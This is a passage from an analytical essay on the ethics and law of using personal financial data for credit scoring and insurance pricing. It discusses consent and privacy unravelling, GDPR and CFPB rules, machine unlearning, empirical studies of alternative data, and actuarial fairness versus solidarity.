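| None | $100 to $1,000 | $550 |
| $100 to $500 | $600 to $1,000 | $800 |
| $100 to $700 | $800 to $1,000 | $900 |
| $100 to $800 | $900 and $1,000 | $950 |
| $100 to $900 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Once everyone else has shared their records, the insurer can identify the costliest customer by their silence as surely as by their records. Everybody who shared did so voluntarily and saved money by doing it. Yet the customers who cost the insurer $600, $700, $800 and $900 now pay those amounts, and each would have paid $550 if nobody had been able to share. They consented to the best option left after other people's consent had removed the $550 price.

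Peppet's conclusion raises a problem for privacy laws that rely on giving people control over their data. Control doesn't prevent unravelling, because low-cost customers use it to disclose their data. Whether those customers are entitled to stop subsidising the others is a separate question about fair prices.

The argument holds only if customers can easily prove what they will cost to insure and know roughly how their costs compare with other customers'. The insurer must also notice who stays silent and raise their price accordingly, and the law must allow this. If sharing is a nuisance, or people value their privacy, the process can stop early. Suppose that each of the ten would pay $120 a year to keep their records private. The last three then stay silent and pay $900 each, because even the one who costs the least, at $800, would save only $100 by sharing.

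People who refuse on principle also slow the unravelling. If the customer who costs $200 never shares, whatever the price, the unravelling stops with that customer and the three costliest still not sharing, and each of the four pays $725. That customer pays $525 more than they cost, and the other three together pay $525 less. People who protect their privacy in this market can therefore end up subsidizing costlier customers, which probably limits how many will do it for long.

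Real markets seem to unravel only partly. Jin, Luca and Martin tested the theory with a laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). Players who knew a number could reveal it or keep quiet, and other players had to guess it. Those with bad numbers often kept quiet, and the guessers weren't suspicious enough of silence. An insurer with claims data on its silent customers is less likely to make that mistake. But in *Buying Data from Consumers* (2021), Jin and Vasserman studied an American car insurer that offered to monitor people's driving. Only a small minority of new customers signed up, even though safe drivers could expect a discount.

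So unravelling is a risk in these markets, but it is not yet general. It is most likely where sharing data takes a few seconds and most applicants already do it, and open banking has removed much of the effort. A lender may not need to charge more to applicants who won't connect an account, because it can refuse to lend to them.

### People who never agreed

Nadia's consent also covers information about other people. If her sister sends her $200 towards the garage bill, the lender sees the sister's name and perhaps a note saying why. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, calls such people "silent parties" in its 2020 guidelines on payment services. It accepts that a firm may process their data to provide the service the customer requested, but generally not for other purposes.

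Training affects a much larger group, most of whom are not in the records. A lender can fit a model to the accounts of customers who agreed and then apply what it learns to those who did not. A short application form or a credit file may give it enough information about a person to do this. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority", because a few volunteers can reveal things about everyone who resembles them. They cite a Facebook study by Mislove and colleagues, *You Are Who You Know* (2010), which found that personal attributes could often be inferred across a network when only 20% of users had disclosed theirs.

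This also distorts the price of data. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues modelled the effect in *Too Much Data* (2022). In a simplified version, Nadia would want $100 for her records, and Ben, a colleague with very similar finances, would accept $20 for his. Ben's records are worth $60 to a lender, partly because they reveal 90% of what Nadia's would. The lender buys them for $20. It gains $40, Ben breaks even, and Nadia loses $90 worth of privacy without selling anything. Together, they are $50 worse off. Nadia now has only $10 of privacy left to protect, so she would sell her own records for $11.

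A low price for personal data is therefore weak evidence that people don't care about it. In the full model, the loss can be so large that people would be better off if the data market were shut down. But this result depends on how much people lose when a firm can predict their behaviour, and some people gain. For example, a careful borrower with no credit history may benefit if a lender can use other people's records to recognise that she is careful.

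One reply is that statistical knowledge in general involves applying what is learned from some people to others who never agreed to take part. Volunteers in medical studies helped to establish that smoking causes lung cancer, and smokers who refused to take part had no right to stop doctors applying the finding to them. Life insurers have used records of other people's deaths to set premiums for centuries. If everyone affected by a correlation could veto it, learning about groups of people would be nearly impossible.

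This reply shows that firms don't need permission from everybody a model might describe, but it doesn't show that they may use the knowledge however they like. A doctor uses the smoking study to help the patient, while a lender may use Ben's records to charge Nadia more. A society can welcome the first use and restrict the second. But clearer consent from Ben won't answer an objection to how the lender uses his records.

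Some scholars conclude that people should govern data collectively. Salomé Viljoen argues in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021) that data matters mainly because of how it relates people to one another, so individual choices can't properly represent the interests at stake. The Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data* notes a policy debate over how far data should belong to consumers or financial institutions. On Viljoen's view, neither form of ownership would be enough, since Ben could own his records outright and still sell information about Nadia. Legislatures could instead decide which uses to allow, or members of a data trust or cooperative could appoint someone to negotiate for all of them.

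Collective decisions can harm a minority of members, though. Predicted costs are often skewed, with many customers a little below the average and a few far above it. Most members of a cooperative might then vote to share all their data because they would pay less, while the few with high costs would lose their privacy and pay more. Collective governance would need to protect those few, and it would then start to resemble ordinary anti-discrimination and consumer law.

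### Secondary use under European law

Under the EU's GDPR, consent is one of six lawful bases for using personal data, and a lender can often rely on another, such as needing the data for a contract. A customer who clicks "approve" for open banking has therefore not necessarily given consent in the GDPR sense, even though payments law requires their explicit agreement.

If a bank wants to train a credit model on payment data it collected to run people's accounts, it has to consider the purpose first. Under the principle of purpose limitation, a firm must collect data for specified purposes and may not later use it in an incompatible way. Compatibility depends on factors such as how closely the purposes are linked, the relationship between the firm and the customer, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect people, and safeguards such as pseudonymisation. A fraud model probably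 passes, since customers expect a bank to protect their accounts. A credit model for the same bank's borrowers is less clearly compatible, and a model that predicts how much profit each customer will yield seems even less so.

The GDPR treats statistical research as compatible with the purpose for which the data was originally collected. This provision is hard to apply to training a credit model because, according to the preamble, the results of such research should not support decisions about any particular person, and credit models are built to make those decisions.

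The rules are stricter for a company that reads accounts held at other institutions. The EU's payment services directive limits what licensed account information services may do with the data. In its 2020 guidelines, the EDPB interpreted the directive as ruling out other uses unless the customer gives separate consent under the GDPR or a law provides for the use. Nadia's bank could therefore have more freedom to train models on her payments than a company she chose to give access to them.

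The bank also needs a lawful basis for the training. Consent is awkward because customers can withdraw it, so many firms prefer legitimate interests. To use this basis, a firm must have a real and lawful interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and people's rights and interests must not outweigh it. Customers can object, and the firm must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. Sensitive data, such as health information, needs a further justification.

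The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, applies this test to AI models. It confirms that legitimate interests can sometimes justify training, depending partly on whether a firm could reach its goal with less personal data and whether people could reasonably have expected the use. In Revolut's case, a regulator would have to decide whether the extra accuracy from pre-training makes it necessary to use the records of customers who never applied for credit.

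The opinion expressly does not analyse sensitive data, automated decisions or the compatibility of purposes, three of the hardest issues for a bank. A transaction foundation model fits the law especially badly because its developer trains it before deciding on all the tasks it will perform. Britain kept very similar rules after leaving the EU, but the opinion doesn't bind British regulators.

### The American open banking rule

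The CFPB's October 2024 open banking rule, which implements section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, gives people the right to send their account data to another firm. The CFPB's *§ 1033.421 Third party obligations* limits the receiving firm to what is "reasonably necessary" to provide the product or service the customer requested. Targeted advertising, cross-selling and selling the data never count as part of another product. An authorisation to collect data lasts at most a year unless the customer renews it.

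Many companies asked the CFPB to let customers opt in to secondary uses. The CFPB refused, because people who face many choices in a row may get tired and agree to terms they haven't considered. A firm may still offer data sales or advertising as a standalone product with its own authorisation, as long as the customer could get it without taking anything else. Critics said the refusal overrode people's choices. The CFPB replied that someone who acts on a customer's behalf owes them loyalty, much as an agent does, and shouldn't use their request for a loan to get permission for something else.

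The rule still allows some model training. Firms may use the data to improve the product a customer requested, and the CFPB cites training a fraud detection algorithm as one permitted use. So Nadia's lender could probably use her payments to improve its loan model, but not to build a model for marketing insurance. It's less clear what the lender could do with a foundation model that serves both purposes.

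Removing names doesn't lift the restrictions. Companies argued that new entrants need de-identified data to train models and that banks can use their own customers' data far more freely, but the CFPB worried that firms would launch products mainly to accumulate such data. However, the limits on secondary use don't apply to new data that a firm needs to generate from the payments to provide the service. A lender might argue that this exception covers Nadia's risk score, or even an embedding of her whole history. The limits also don't apply to what a bank learns by running its own customers' accounts.

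The CFPB cannot currently enforce the rule. A bank and two banking associations sued, and a federal court in Kentucky blocked enforcement, finding that the agency had probably exceeded its authority. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Open Banking Regulation in 2026* (2026), an appeal is on hold while the CFPB rewrites the rule, though state officials might argue that they can still enforce the existing version. The article, which a law firm published in June, lists lighter restrictions on secondary use among the possible changes. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA and AELP Urge CFPB to Maintain Core Protections in Section 1033* (2025) had asked the agency to keep the existing restrictions.

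Consumer Finance Monitor later reported that the CFPB had sent its replacement proposal to the White House for review, which normally takes up to 90 days. As of 6 August 2026, the text was not public, and it was not known whether the proposal would keep the secondary-use limits.

Other proposals differ on the same point. A New York bill, still in committee in June, would limit firms to the data they need for the product the customer requests. The GUARD Financial Data Act, a bill in Congress, would limit them to what is reasonably necessary "for each stated purpose". Because the firm states the purposes, a lender could presumably include training models among them.

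### Withdrawing from a trained model

A lender can routinely delete a customer's record from its database, but this doesn't change the weights of a model already trained on that record. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier processing unlawful, so training the model was lawful if the consent was valid at the time. Whether the lender must also change the model depends largely on whether the model still contains personal data. The EDPB's opinion counts a model as anonymous only if the chance of extracting people's data from it, whether by direct attack or through ordinary queries, is insignificant.

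The American rule is more lenient. After a customer revokes access, a firm must stop using and keeping the data unless the requested service still requires it. But the CFPB accepts in a footnote that removing a person's data from fraud prevention and product improvement models may be infeasible, and says that a firm may keep the data in that case.

Machine unlearning tries to do better. Let A be the training procedure, D the training data and x the record to remove. An unlearning procedure U is exact if

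**U(A(D), D, x) has the same distribution as A(D without x)**

In other words, the firm ends up with a model it might equally have produced without the person's data. Retraining from scratch achieves this but means repeating all the training. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed a faster method in *Machine Unlearning* (2021). A lender with 100,000 borrowers could divide them into 20 groups, train a separate model on each, and combine the predictions. To remove Nadia, it would retrain only the model for her group of 5,000. On a dataset of shopping histories, the method was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining. But each model is trained on less data, which can reduce accuracy, especially for rare kinds of customer.

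Approximate methods adjust the existing weights instead, and outsiders can't easily tell whether they worked. Thudi, Jia and colleagues showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2022) that different datasets can lead to the same weights, so a regulator can't prove from the finished model that a firm has unlearned someone's data and has to check the procedure. Unlearning can even expose the person who asked for it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues showed in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2021) that an attacker who compares the model before and after a deletion can sometimes infer whose record was deleted.

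Even perfect unlearning would do little for Nadia. Like differential privacy, it protects the data she contributes to training, but a lender or insurer could still use the model to make predictions about her.

When a firm should never have had the data, a regulator can make it delete the models trained on that data as well as the records. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, has done this to several companies. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo storage app, delete facial recognition models developed with users' photos, after alleging that the company had misled people about the feature. In 2022 it imposed similar terms on WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over data collected from children without their parents' permission. The European Data Protection Board has likewise said in an opinion that European regulators may order a firm to erase a model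 it trained unlawfully, if lesser measures would not be enough.

Orders to delete a model address a weakness in fines and data deletion. If a company can keep the model, it keeps most of what it gained by taking the data, even after deleting the records. But the sanction is blunt. A lender might lose a model trained on ten million customers because it lacked valid consent from fifty thousand, and the older model that replaces it might refuse people the better one would have approved. Retraining without the fifty thousand would usually be fairer, if the lender could show which records were theirs.

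Neither of these cases involved credit scoring or insurance pricing, and the FTC could not simply extend the remedy to the whole industry. Its authority covers online lenders and data brokers but not banks, and the law leaves most insurance regulation to the states.

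## Does more data widen access to credit, and who pays for it?

The strongest moral argument for collecting this data is that some people can't borrow without it. Someone who has just moved to a new country, or has always paid in cash, may have no credit file, and a lender that can't tell careful applicants from reckless ones has to treat them all alike. The CFPB estimates that about 32 million American adults had no credit score in 2020 (Zhao and Cochran, *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, 2025).

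Suppose 100 people without credit files apply for the same loan. Eighty of them have a 3% chance of defaulting and twenty have a 28% chance, but the lender sees only an average risk of 8%. If it loses 60% of the balance on each default and needs another 11% for its costs and profit, as Nadia's lender did, it has to charge everyone 15.8%. With bank records that separate the two groups, it could charge the eighty 12.8%. It would charge the other twenty 27.8% or, more likely, reject them.

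Whether anyone loses depends on what the lender would have done without the records. If it rejects everyone with a predicted risk above 5%, it would have refused all hundred applicants. With the records, eighty get a loan and the other twenty are no worse off, except that they have disclosed their bank records to the lender. But if it would have lent to everyone at 15.8%, using the records saves eighty people three percentage points each and makes the other twenty pay twelve points more, so the savings and extra charges cancel out. The case for inclusion is therefore much stronger for people whom lenders refuse as a group than for people who could already borrow.

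Most studies of the question measure a model by its AUC, the same ranking measure as Revolut's ROC-AUC. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. A higher AUC doesn't guarantee more approvals, because a lender can use a better ranking to refuse people as well as to accept them.

### Supermarket purchases

Lee, Yang and Anderson (2024), in *Using Grocery Data for Credit Decisions*, studied 30,089 customers of an Asian conglomerate that owns both a credit card issuer and a supermarket chain. They matched each person's loyalty card purchases to their credit card repayments between 2017 and mid-2019, then tried to predict defaults with and without the grocery data. About half the customers had no credit score.

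People who bought cigarettes or energy drinks were more likely to miss payments, while people who bought fresh milk or vinegar dressings tended to pay on time, even after the researchers accounted for income and credit scores. People with regular habits, such as shopping on the same day each week, also tended to repay reliably. Adding grocery data to details like income and occupation raised the AUC by 3.1 to 7.7 percentage points for people without a credit score. The gain was 0.4 to 2.5 points for people with one.

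It is less clear that any applicant gained. In the simulation of card approvals, the issuer first screens people using standard data, then uses grocery data to recheck those it has provisionally approved, so the second check can only lead to rejections. Profit per applicant rose by 1.46% among people without a credit score and by 0.025% among the rest, because the issuer avoided some defaulters. Lee and colleagues present this as one possible way to use the data, and an issuer could instead recheck the people it had refused. But everyone in the sample already had a card, so the researchers had no repayment records for anyone the issuer had turned away.

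The same three researchers later found much better evidence from Peru that more data widens access to credit. *Who Benefits from Alternative Data for Credit Scoring?* (Lee, Yang and Anderson, 2026) combined a company's loyalty and card repayment data with official records of people's borrowing. When retail purchases were added to a simulated approval process, the approval rate for people with no credit history rose from 16% to between 31% and 48%. The rate for people with a credit history stayed at around 88%. No real cards were issued in the simulation, but the gains went to the people inclusion is meant to help, and others seem to have lost little. Similarly, *FinTech Lending to Borrowers with No Credit History* (Chioda, Gertler and colleagues, 2024) found that purchases through a Mexican delivery app helped to predict repayment by first-time borrowers.

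New data can still help one group more than another. Lee and Yang (2024), in *Properties of Alternative Data for Fairer Credit Risk Predictions*, used supermarket and card records from 30,005 people, 86% of them men. With traditional data alone, the model was about 2.3% less accurate for women than for men. They then added purchases from each of 410 product categories, one at a time. The most helpful category reduced the gap by 142%, making the model more accurate for women than for men, and the least helpful widened it by 70%. They suggest a reason with a hypothetical example. If nearly all men bought cigarettes, cigarette purchases would be little help in predicting which men will default but might help a lot in predicting which women will.

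### Bank transactions

An earlier study by FinRegLab, an American research non-profit, used records from six firms that already assessed applicants on the money moving through their accounts. FinRegLab's 2025 study, by Zhao and Cochran, is more informative because it separates the effect of new data from that of a new method. JPMorgan Chase and Capital One supported the work.

Zhao and Cochran studied 424,546 people who opened a credit account between April 2018 and March 2019. They had each person's credit file and at least six months of history from a main current account. A borrower counted as defaulting if, within a year, they fell 90 days behind, went bankrupt, or lost the car or house that secured the loan, or if the lender wrote off the debt. About 2.25% defaulted. Zhao and Cochran fitted models to credit files, bank data or both, using logistic regression and XGBoost, the tree-based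 method from the British study of personal traits.

Logistic regression on credit files scored an AUC of 0.865. Adding bank data raised it to 0.868, while switching to XGBoost with no new data raised it to 0.883, a gain about six times as large. Making both changes raised the AUC to 0.885. Bank data without credit files scored 0.799 at best, well below the other results but far better than guessing.

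Zhao and Cochran also simulated a cautious lender that refuses anyone with a predicted default risk above 3%. The table shows the share of borrowers this lender would approve using the XGBoost model.

| Borrowers | Credit file only | Credit file and bank data |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 67.7% | 68.2% |
| Recent serious credit problems | 13.1% | 15.0% |
| Black or Hispanic | 60.2% | 60.7% |
| White | 71.5% | 71.9% |
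| Income above $51,000 | 72.3% | 73.1% |
| Income of $51,000 or less | 43.0% | 42.0% |

FinRegLab (2025) said that the two innovations can expand access to credit without increasing lenders' risk. That is true for borrowers as a whole, and the bank data helped people with recent credit problems most. But the data slightly reduced approvals for people on lower incomes. Their approval rate fell more with logistic regression, from 40.3% to 38.5%, and more still when the researchers added bank data to a standard credit score, from 41.4% to 38.2%.

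Zhao and Cochran point out that the models with bank data also approved fewer lower-income people who went on to default, which protects them from debts they can't repay. The numbers only weakly support this defence. With bank data, the XGBoost model approves about nine fewer of every 1,000 lower-income people. Roughly 50 of the 1,000 would default at the sample's rate, and the share of those defaulters who get approved falls from 5.9% to 5.4%, a difference of less than one person. Even if defaults were twice as common in the national population that the simulation represents, nearly all of the nine would have repaid. Any strict cut-off has this effect, because someone just above a 3% limit on default risk still has about a 97% chance of repaying.

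Switching from logistic regression to XGBoost on the same credit files raised the approval rate for lower-income people with credit files from 40.3% to 43.0%. A lender that wants to approve more of these people would therefore do better to change its modeling method than to collect their bank records.

The results provide much less evidence about people without credit files, who should benefit most. Zhao and Cochran left out anyone without a credit score, and only about 3,000 people in their data had a score but two or fewer credit accounts. They believe bank data would have helped more if the sample had included more such people, but acknowledge they can't show it.

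They also estimate that lenders could use bank data to score between 18 and 40 million Americans who have no credit score. They based that range on a total of 50 million people without scores, which came from old CFPB figures. Applying the same proportions to the CFPB's newer total of 32 million gives roughly 12 to 26 million.

Similar evidence exists for small firms. Howell and Matsumoto's *Sharpening the Focus* (2025) covers more than 38,000 loans from two online lenders, and FinRegLab reports that cash-flow data was particularly useful for assessing young and financially constrained businesses.

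### Better predictions and thin files

In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when American mortgage lenders use machine learning to predict default more accurately from the same data. They found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the change. In their model of the mortgage market, machine learning widened the differences in interest rates both between and within racial groups.

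A more flexible model can do this even without inferring anyone's race. Suppose default risk rises slowly with debt at first, then steeply. A traditional model that fits a straight line to this curve will underestimate the risk for people with very small or very large debts and overestimate it for people in the middle. A flexible model corrects both errors, so people in the middle pay less and people at the extremes pay more. If one group has more members with very large debts, perhaps because their families had less wealth to help them, more of its members will pay higher prices. Fuster and colleagues attribute most of the widening to this kind of flexibility, and less to the model reconstructing race from other variables.

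In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) linked credit records for 50 million people to property and marketing data, then tested how well a widely used credit score, VantageScore 3.0, predicted later defaults among mortgage applicants. Its accuracy, measured by AUC, was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest. A lender that knows a score is unreliable gives it less weight and relies more on the average for similar applicants, so a careful borrower with little credit history finds it hard to show that they are a lower risk than that average.

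To find the cause of the gap in accuracy, Blattner and Nelson built their own models from 219 items in the credit files. The gap barely narrowed when they trained a separate model for each group or gave minority applicants more weight in training. Differences in the files explained about half of it. Minority and low-income applicants more often had short histories, past defaults or few kinds of loan, and such files are less useful for predicting what a person will do next.

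They also estimated what would happen if the score were equally accurate for everyone. Approvals of minority applicants would rise by eight percentage points, closing about half of the gap with other applicants. Nearly half of that increase would come from lenders approving good risks they had previously refused. Approvals of low-income applicants would rise by only 0.8 percentage points, partly because a more accurate score would also identify more people whom lenders should not have approved.

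The two findings call for different remedies. The new predictions that Fuster and colleagues studied may well be accurate, and some borrowers would pay more because the old model had underestimated their risk. Collecting more data would probably widen the differences in what borrowers pay even further. A society that objects has to change how lenders use accurate predictions, for example by limiting how much interest rates can vary or by subsidising some loans. Whether it should object depends on whether risk-based pricing is fair. The good borrowers in Blattner and Nelson's study need lenders to know more about them. A limit on rates won't help someone who is rejected because their credit file is nearly empty, and it could hurt them if the lender would have approved the loan only at a higher rate.

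Without some way to start a credit record, people who can't borrow today will have no repayment history to show lenders later. People with thin credit files might build a better record by having their rent payments reported to a credit bureau or by taking out a small first loan. They could also share their bank data, but they would then give up privacy to get credit that people with long credit files can get without revealing their purchases.

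Zhao and Cochran's results suggest that the modeling method may matter more than Blattner and Nelson found. With logistic regression, the AUC was 0.025 lower for Black and Hispanic borrowers than for white ones. XGBoost reduced the gap to 0.014, and adding bank data reduced it only slightly further, to 0.012. But their sample contains few people with thin credit files and nobody who had been turned down by every lender, so it leaves out many of the people Blattner and Nelson were worried about.

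### The people lenders refused

A lender has no repayment records for applicants it refused, so its training data has the least information about the people new data is supposed to help.

Suppose 1,000 people without credit files apply to a lender, and it accepts the 100 with long-standing public sector jobs. Three of them default. A model trained on those 100 will estimate a 3% risk of default for people without files. The rate among the other 900 might be 13%, or it might be 4%, in which case the lender is turning away hundreds of good customers and will never find out. Adding the rejected applicants' supermarket purchases or bank transactions to the model won't solve the problem, because the lender still doesn't know whether those applicants would have repaid.

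Lee and Yang acknowledge this gap in their training data, and that their results apply mainly to people the card issuer would probably have accepted anyway. Zhao and Cochran argue that the gap matters less in their study because their data includes people whom one lender refused and another accepted. This argument is reasonable for most borrowers, but not for people whom every lender refused.

The most direct remedy is to lend to a random sample of the people a lender would normally refuse. Suppose it refuses 10,000 applicants and offers 200 of them, chosen at random, a loan of $500. In the next model's training data, each of the 200 represents 50 refused applicants. If 15% default and the lender loses 60% of what they owe, the experiment costs it $9,000. The lender would then know that the default rate among everyone it refuses is probably between 10% and 20%. That estimate may be accurate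 enough to show whether its cut-off is far too strict, but the sample would include too few people from a small group, such as carers, to show much about them.

This experiment harms borrowers as well as the lender. Thirty people end up with a debt they can't repay, and perhaps a damaged credit record, so that the lender can learn from the results. The lender could reduce the harm by keeping the loans small, charging its ordinary rate and leaving out applicants who plainly can't afford the repayments, but it would then learn nothing about the people it left out.

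Blattner and Nelson estimated the default risk of rejected applicants in two ways that don't require risky new loans. First, they looked at how rejected mortgage applicants repaid their credit cards and car loans over the next two years. This works well for mortgages because more than 90% of applicants had some other loan, but it can't work for someone who has never borrowed. Second, they used the Community Reinvestment Act, a 1977 law under which regulators examine whether banks serve their local communities. Banks tend to lend more just before an exam. If a bank makes ten extra loans and has three extra defaults, the default rate among people it would otherwise have refused is 30%. This method measures risk only for applicants close to the cut-off.

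### Does access to credit help people?

The argument for inclusion also assumes that people are better off with a loan. If Nadia borrows to repair the car that takes her to work, she can repay the loan from the wages she would otherwise have lost. But credit can only do so much to relieve poverty, because the borrower has to pay it back with interest. Someone whose rent and food cost $200 a month more than they earn can cover the difference for five months with a $1,000 loan. After that they still have the same monthly shortfall, and they also have a debt to repay.

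The evidence on what loans do for people is mixed. In an experiment reported in Karlan and Zinman's *Expanding Credit Access* (2010), a South African lender encouraged its staff to approve a random selection of applicants they had narrowly rejected. The applicants benefited on a wide range of measures, even though the loans were expensive, and there was some evidence that the lender profited. *Invisible Primes* (Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael, 2022) found that loans from an online platform improved the finances of Americans who had low credit scores and short credit histories but were unlikely to default.

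Approval rates are a poor measure of inclusion unless they are reported with the price of the loans and some evidence of how the borrowers fared. Carrell and Zinman found in *In Harm's Way?* (2014) that access to payday loans, which are small, short-term and very expensive, worsened the job performance of US Air Force personnel. Banerjee, Karlan and Zinman reviewed six randomised trials of microcredit in 2015 and described its effects as modestly positive but not transformative.

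In a 2021 article for the IMF, the legal scholar Nikita Aggarwal accepts that better data can help people get credit who had none before, often people from ethnic minorities and poorer households. But lenders can also use it to target the most vulnerable consumers with bad offers and to pursue poor borrowers more aggressively for their debts. For example, a responsible lender would treat Nadia's overdraft fee and her two repayments to an instalment lender as a warning that she may struggle with another loan. But a predatory lender could train a model on the same features to predict who will accept a very expensive loan, then send her an advertisement on 13 June, the day her account went below zero.

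There is good evidence that firms sell lists suited to marketing harmful loans. The Senate Commerce Committee's 2013 staff report described data brokers grouping people under names such as "Rural and Barely Making It" and "Credit Crunched: City Families". There is far less public evidence about how often lenders buy such lists for that purpose, since neither brokers nor lenders have much reason to disclose it.

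Banning the data would also stop a careful lender from using it to approve someone without a credit file. A narrower rule could let lenders use transactions to assess people who have applied for a loan, but not to decide whom to approach. The CFPB's suspended open banking rule would do roughly this for data that a lender obtains from another bank, but it wouldn't stop Nadia's own bank from using her transactions to decide when to offer her a loan.

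## Is it fair to charge people what a model predicts they will cost, or will pay?

Nadia's June payments raised her interest rate from 13.4% to 16.4%. Her lender would say that people with accounts like hers default more often, so lending to them costs more, and that she should pay the difference. Insurers have used this defence for much longer. They call the principle behind it actuarial fairness, which means that each customer should pay their own expected cost. Landes (2015), in *How Fair Is Actuarial Fairness?*, takes the definition from the industry, which holds that premiums should match expected losses as closely as possible.

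The main rival is solidarity, the view that insurance should share risks people did not choose. On this view, a driver shouldn't pay more for having a disability or living in a poor district, because insurance exists to protect people from bad luck.

American law mostly favours actuarial fairness in car and home insurance. In the early twentieth century, most states passed laws against "unfair discrimination" in premiums, meaning price differences that don't reflect differences in expected losses and expenses. Insurers had wanted rules to prevent price wars that could bankrupt them. The idea that such laws also protect customers from unfair treatment came later.

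### Four people in one pool

Suppose an insurer covers four people for a year. Asha and Bill each have expected claims of $200, Carla has $400 and Dan has $800. To cover claims alone, the insurer needs $1,600. It can charge everyone the average, $400, or charge each person their own expected cost. An insurer with mediocre data might fall in between. If it can see that Carla and Dan are riskier than the others but can't tell them apart, it will charge them $600 each.

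| Customer | Price with no data | Price with some data | Price with full data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | $400 | $200 | $200 |
| Bill | $400 | $200 | $200 |
| Carla | $400 | $600 | $400 |
| Dan | $400 | $600 | $800 |
| Total | $1,600 | $1,600 | $1,600 |

With full data, Asha and Bill each pay $200 less than they would at a single price, and Dan pays $400 more. The four customers have the same accidents as before and the insurer still pays out $1,600, so the finer data has only moved money between them.

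Total claims fall only if somebody behaves differently. Suppose Dan could spend $50 on a device that reduces his expected claims by $150. If he pays his own expected cost, his premium falls by $150 and he saves $100 overall. If all four share the cost equally, everyone's premium falls by $37.50, so Dan loses $12.50 and has no financial reason to buy the device.

Charging drivers what a model predicts they will cost can encourage them to prevent claims only if they can change whatever raises their premiums and the change makes claims less likely. A 19-year-old who pays more because of his age can't do anything about it. A driver who pays more because of his credit file can pay down his cards and get a cheaper policy without driving any better.

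Lenders can also use data to reduce their losses by refusing people who would have defaulted. An insurer that refuses Dan saves itself $800, but he will still have the accidents, and he or the people he hits will have to pay for them.

### The case for individual premiums

Under the single premium, Asha pays $400 for cover that should cost $200, and the rest goes towards Dan's claims. She objects to paying more than her share before anyone knows who will have an accident. She can't object to money moving from people who turn out not to need it to people who do, because all insurance does that.

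This is a moral claim, and it depends on what Asha's share is. Landes describes insurance as a cooperative device and notes that actuarial fairness raises the question of how to divide the gains and burdens of cooperation. Asha can't pool risks on her own. Charging people their expected cost is one way to divide the total cost among people who need each other to pool risk, and it needs justification, as an equal split does.

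One possible argument for charging people what a model predicts is that they agree to the price. In *A Contractarian Approach to Actuarial Fairness*, Heras, Pradier and Teira (2024) hold that the fair price of a policy is whatever the two parties agree on when both are equally uncertain about the insured event. This gives a market price some moral standing without relying on what anybody deserves. But it could also count against using the newest data, because an insurer that has studied a customer's bank records alongside those of a million other people may know far more about her chance of claiming than she does, so the two would not be equally uncertain.

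Defenders of individual premiums can even appeal to equality, by comparing what people gain from insurance instead of what they pay. Suppose each of the four would pay up to 25% more than their expected cost to be insured. With individual premiums, Asha and Bill each gain $50, Carla gains $100 and Dan gains $200. With a single premium, Carla still gains $100, but Dan gains $600 while Asha and Bill each lose $150. The total gain is $400 either way, and individual premiums divide it much more evenly. On this argument, Dan may well deserve help, but the government should provide it out of taxes instead of leaving it to whoever happens to share his insurer. If the government doesn't help him, Dan pays the full $800. The argument also treats his $800 risk as a neutral starting point, although that risk may be the very disadvantage that solidarity is meant to correct.

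The same figures show how adverse selection works, which is the tendency of low-risk customers to leave a pool that overcharges them. Asha and Bill would pay at most $250, so they refuse a $400 premium. The premium then rises to $600, the average cost of the remaining two. Carla won't pay more than $500, so she leaves too, and Dan is left alone with a premium of $800. Unlike the unravelling described earlier, this can happen without anybody disclosing anything.

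Adverse selection threatens the stability of the market but has no bearing on what anyone deserves. One insurer can't ignore data that its rivals use, since a rival would offer Asha a policy for $200, but this isn't an argument against a legislature banning all insurers from using it. If everyone has to buy cover and every insurer has to follow the same pricing rules, Asha can't leave the pool and no rival can use the data to offer her a lower price. Many places already require drivers to have insurance, though some people would respond to a higher premium by driving without it.

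One argument for individual premiums is that they reward careful behaviour. Fewer accidents are good for everybody, and careful people may also deserve to pay less. But this argument supports only prices based on things that people can change and that affect how often they make a claim, which excludes much of what a pricing model uses.

### People like you

Dan may never have had an accident, but the insurer charges him $800 because people who resemble him in its data have cost it that much. He could reasonably ask why he should pay for what strangers did.

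Insurers can reply that they can't set a price in advance without judging a customer by other people. Even Dan's own driving record would matter only because other drivers with similar records went on to have more or fewer accidents. An insurer that charged every driver $400 would also be judging him by other people, just a larger and more varied group. So the objection can't be to grouping itself.

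The objection that a model lumps someone in with the wrong people is stronger when the firm could easily find out more about that person and doesn't. Nadia's lender could ask about the $151 she spent at the pharmacy before treating it as a bad sign. But a firm will usually need more information about her to avoid this mistake, so treating her more fairly may leave her with less privacy.

### Circumstances and choices

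Many things that predict cost are circumstances rather than choices, such as the timing of the payment that overdrew Nadia's account. Some philosophers, known as luck egalitarians, think justice requires compensating people for bad luck but not for the results of their own choices. By that standard, a fair insurer could charge Dan more for speeding but not for his age.

Defenders of individual premiums can point out that Asha didn't choose her circumstances either. Dan might have high expected claims because he is rich and owns an expensive car, while Asha drives an old one because she can't afford a better one. A single premium would then take $200 from Asha to subsidize Dan. Sharing risk can therefore hurt the poor, even when it looks generous.

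Choices are also hard to separate from circumstances. Someone may miss a card payment because they forgot, were in hospital, or were getting divorced. To treat these cases differently, an insurer would have to know about the hospital stay and the divorce, so a system that excuses bad luck may require people to reveal more of their private lives.

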